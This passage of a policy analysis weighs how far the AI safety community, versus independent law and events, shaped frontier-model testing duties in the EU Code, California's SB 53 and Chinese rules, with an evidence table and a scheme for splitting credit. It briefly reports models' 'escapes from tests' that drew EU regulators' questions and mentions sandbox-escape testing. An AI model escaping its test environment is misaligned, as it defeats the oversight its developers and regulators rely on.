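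Contacts with foreign researchers grew from 2023. Concordia AI had a staff member on the writing team for Bengio's international report. In July 2024, it hosted a forum that brought together Bengio and Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. Bengio began work on the EU Code a few months later. In February 2025, Chinese institutions launched a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, and its founding members include Shanghai AI Laboratory, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports. Singer and colleagues suspect that the government backed the Chinese counterpart largely to gain a place in international discussions.

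The best-documented transfer of ideas is in Shanghai AI Laboratory's own research. The laboratory and Concordia AI wrote a framework for managing frontier risks, which the laboratory then used to test 18 models. Its report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, cites work on frontier risks by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and METR. The laboratory also used Inspect, testing software from the UK's AI Security Institute. The joint framework is good evidence that the community's methods reached China, but because it binds no company, it does little to show that the community changed any Chinese developer's legal exposure.

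### China's content rules have other origins

China's binding AI rules developed from the Communist Party's concern with controlling information. Singer and colleagues trace them from a 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms, through 2022 rules on deepfakes, to the 2023 rules on generative AI. Sheehan and Singer say the main motive for these rules is to control politically sensitive content, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as lesser concerns.

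The main pressure to loosen the rules was economic. The draft rules on generative AI were more restrictive than the final version of July 2023, which put equal weight on development and safety. Singer and colleagues connect the change with the party's wish to revive growth after its Covid lockdowns. Neither account describes the safety community as starting or softening these rules.

When DeepSeek trains a model to avoid political subjects, the cause is very likely law that arose independently of the safety community. But the filing test doesn't cover frontier risks, so that law probably explained very little frontier risk testing before June 2026.

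### The case for crediting governments and events

A sceptic could say that this exaggerates the community's power. Campaigners often support bills that would pass without them, and SB 53 passed California's Senate by 37 votes to none. The community's allies usually lost when the governor or the industry strongly opposed what they wanted, as happened with SB 1047 and later with the audits in SB 53.

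Events also pushed governments to act. The committee's analysis of SB 53 mentions attempts to influence elections with deepfakes, such as fake calls to New Hampshire voters in President Biden's voice. The escapes from tests that led the EU's AI Office to question OpenAI and Anthropic would worry even a regulator with no ties to the AI safety community. Security agencies had their own reasons to be concerned about hacking, and one of them, the National Security Agency, has a role in the American order of June 2026.

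These points are stronger against the claim that the safety community determined how strict the laws are than against the claim that it determined their subject. Unions and parents' groups supported SB 53, but the law's focus on weapons of mass destruction, autonomous crime and loss of control is closer to safety researchers' concerns than to theirs. Most likely, the community did much to put catastrophic risk into SB 53, and the governor and the industry did much to limit what the law requires.

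The table grades the evidence on this basis.

| Rule or pledge | The community's part | Evidence for that part | Others who shaped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duty to test | Not established | – | EU legislators |
| EU Code, safety chapter | Helped to lead the drafting | Strong | The Commission, developers, other stakeholders |
| SB 53 | Promoted the bill and its predecessor | Strong | Legislators, the governor and his experts, industry |
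| Chinese commitments of 2024 | Indirect, through the Seoul pledges | Moderate | Chinese industry, the British and South Korean governments |
| Framework 2.0 | Probably influenced some ideas | Weak | The cyberspace regulator, companies, universities |
| Chinese content rules | None apparent | – | The Communist Party and its regulators |

"Strong" refers to the evidence that the community took part. It says nothing about how much less testing there would have been without it.

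### How to report the credit

An observer who judges why a developer tests should report three amounts separately:

- testing explained by ties alone, which the developer would do with its present ties and no such law;
- testing explained by law of independent origin;
- testing explained by law that the community helped to shape.

Tests that a company would run for commercial reasons, without ties or law, belong in none of these. Suppose a developer tests in five areas: one for commercial reasons, two because of its ties, one because of an independent law and one because of a law that the community helped to shape. Law then accounts for two areas. The community accounts for between two and three, depending on what would have happened to the shared law without it, so giving a range is more honest than giving a single figure.

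On present evidence, any tests that Meta ran because of SB 53 belong under shared law, as would a manipulation test that OpenAI ran to satisfy the Code. A cyber test that a developer ran to prepare for the federal order of June 2026 would go under independent law, unless someone shows that safety groups helped shape the order. A sandbox-escape test that a Chinese developer ran because of the export rules would provisionally go under independent law too.

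Splitting the shared amount requires a record of who asked for the clause that prompted the test and whether it would have survived without them. California's list of amendments shows what lawmakers removed, but rarely who asked for each change. The EU may have better records, because the AI Office promised to circulate minutes of the developers' workshops. If those minutes and the successive drafts showed that safety researchers had won the requirement for outside testers over everyone else's objections, an observer could credit the community with the tests that followed from it. Without such a record, the amount should stay undivided, because the evidence supports an even split no better than a split of 90 to 10.
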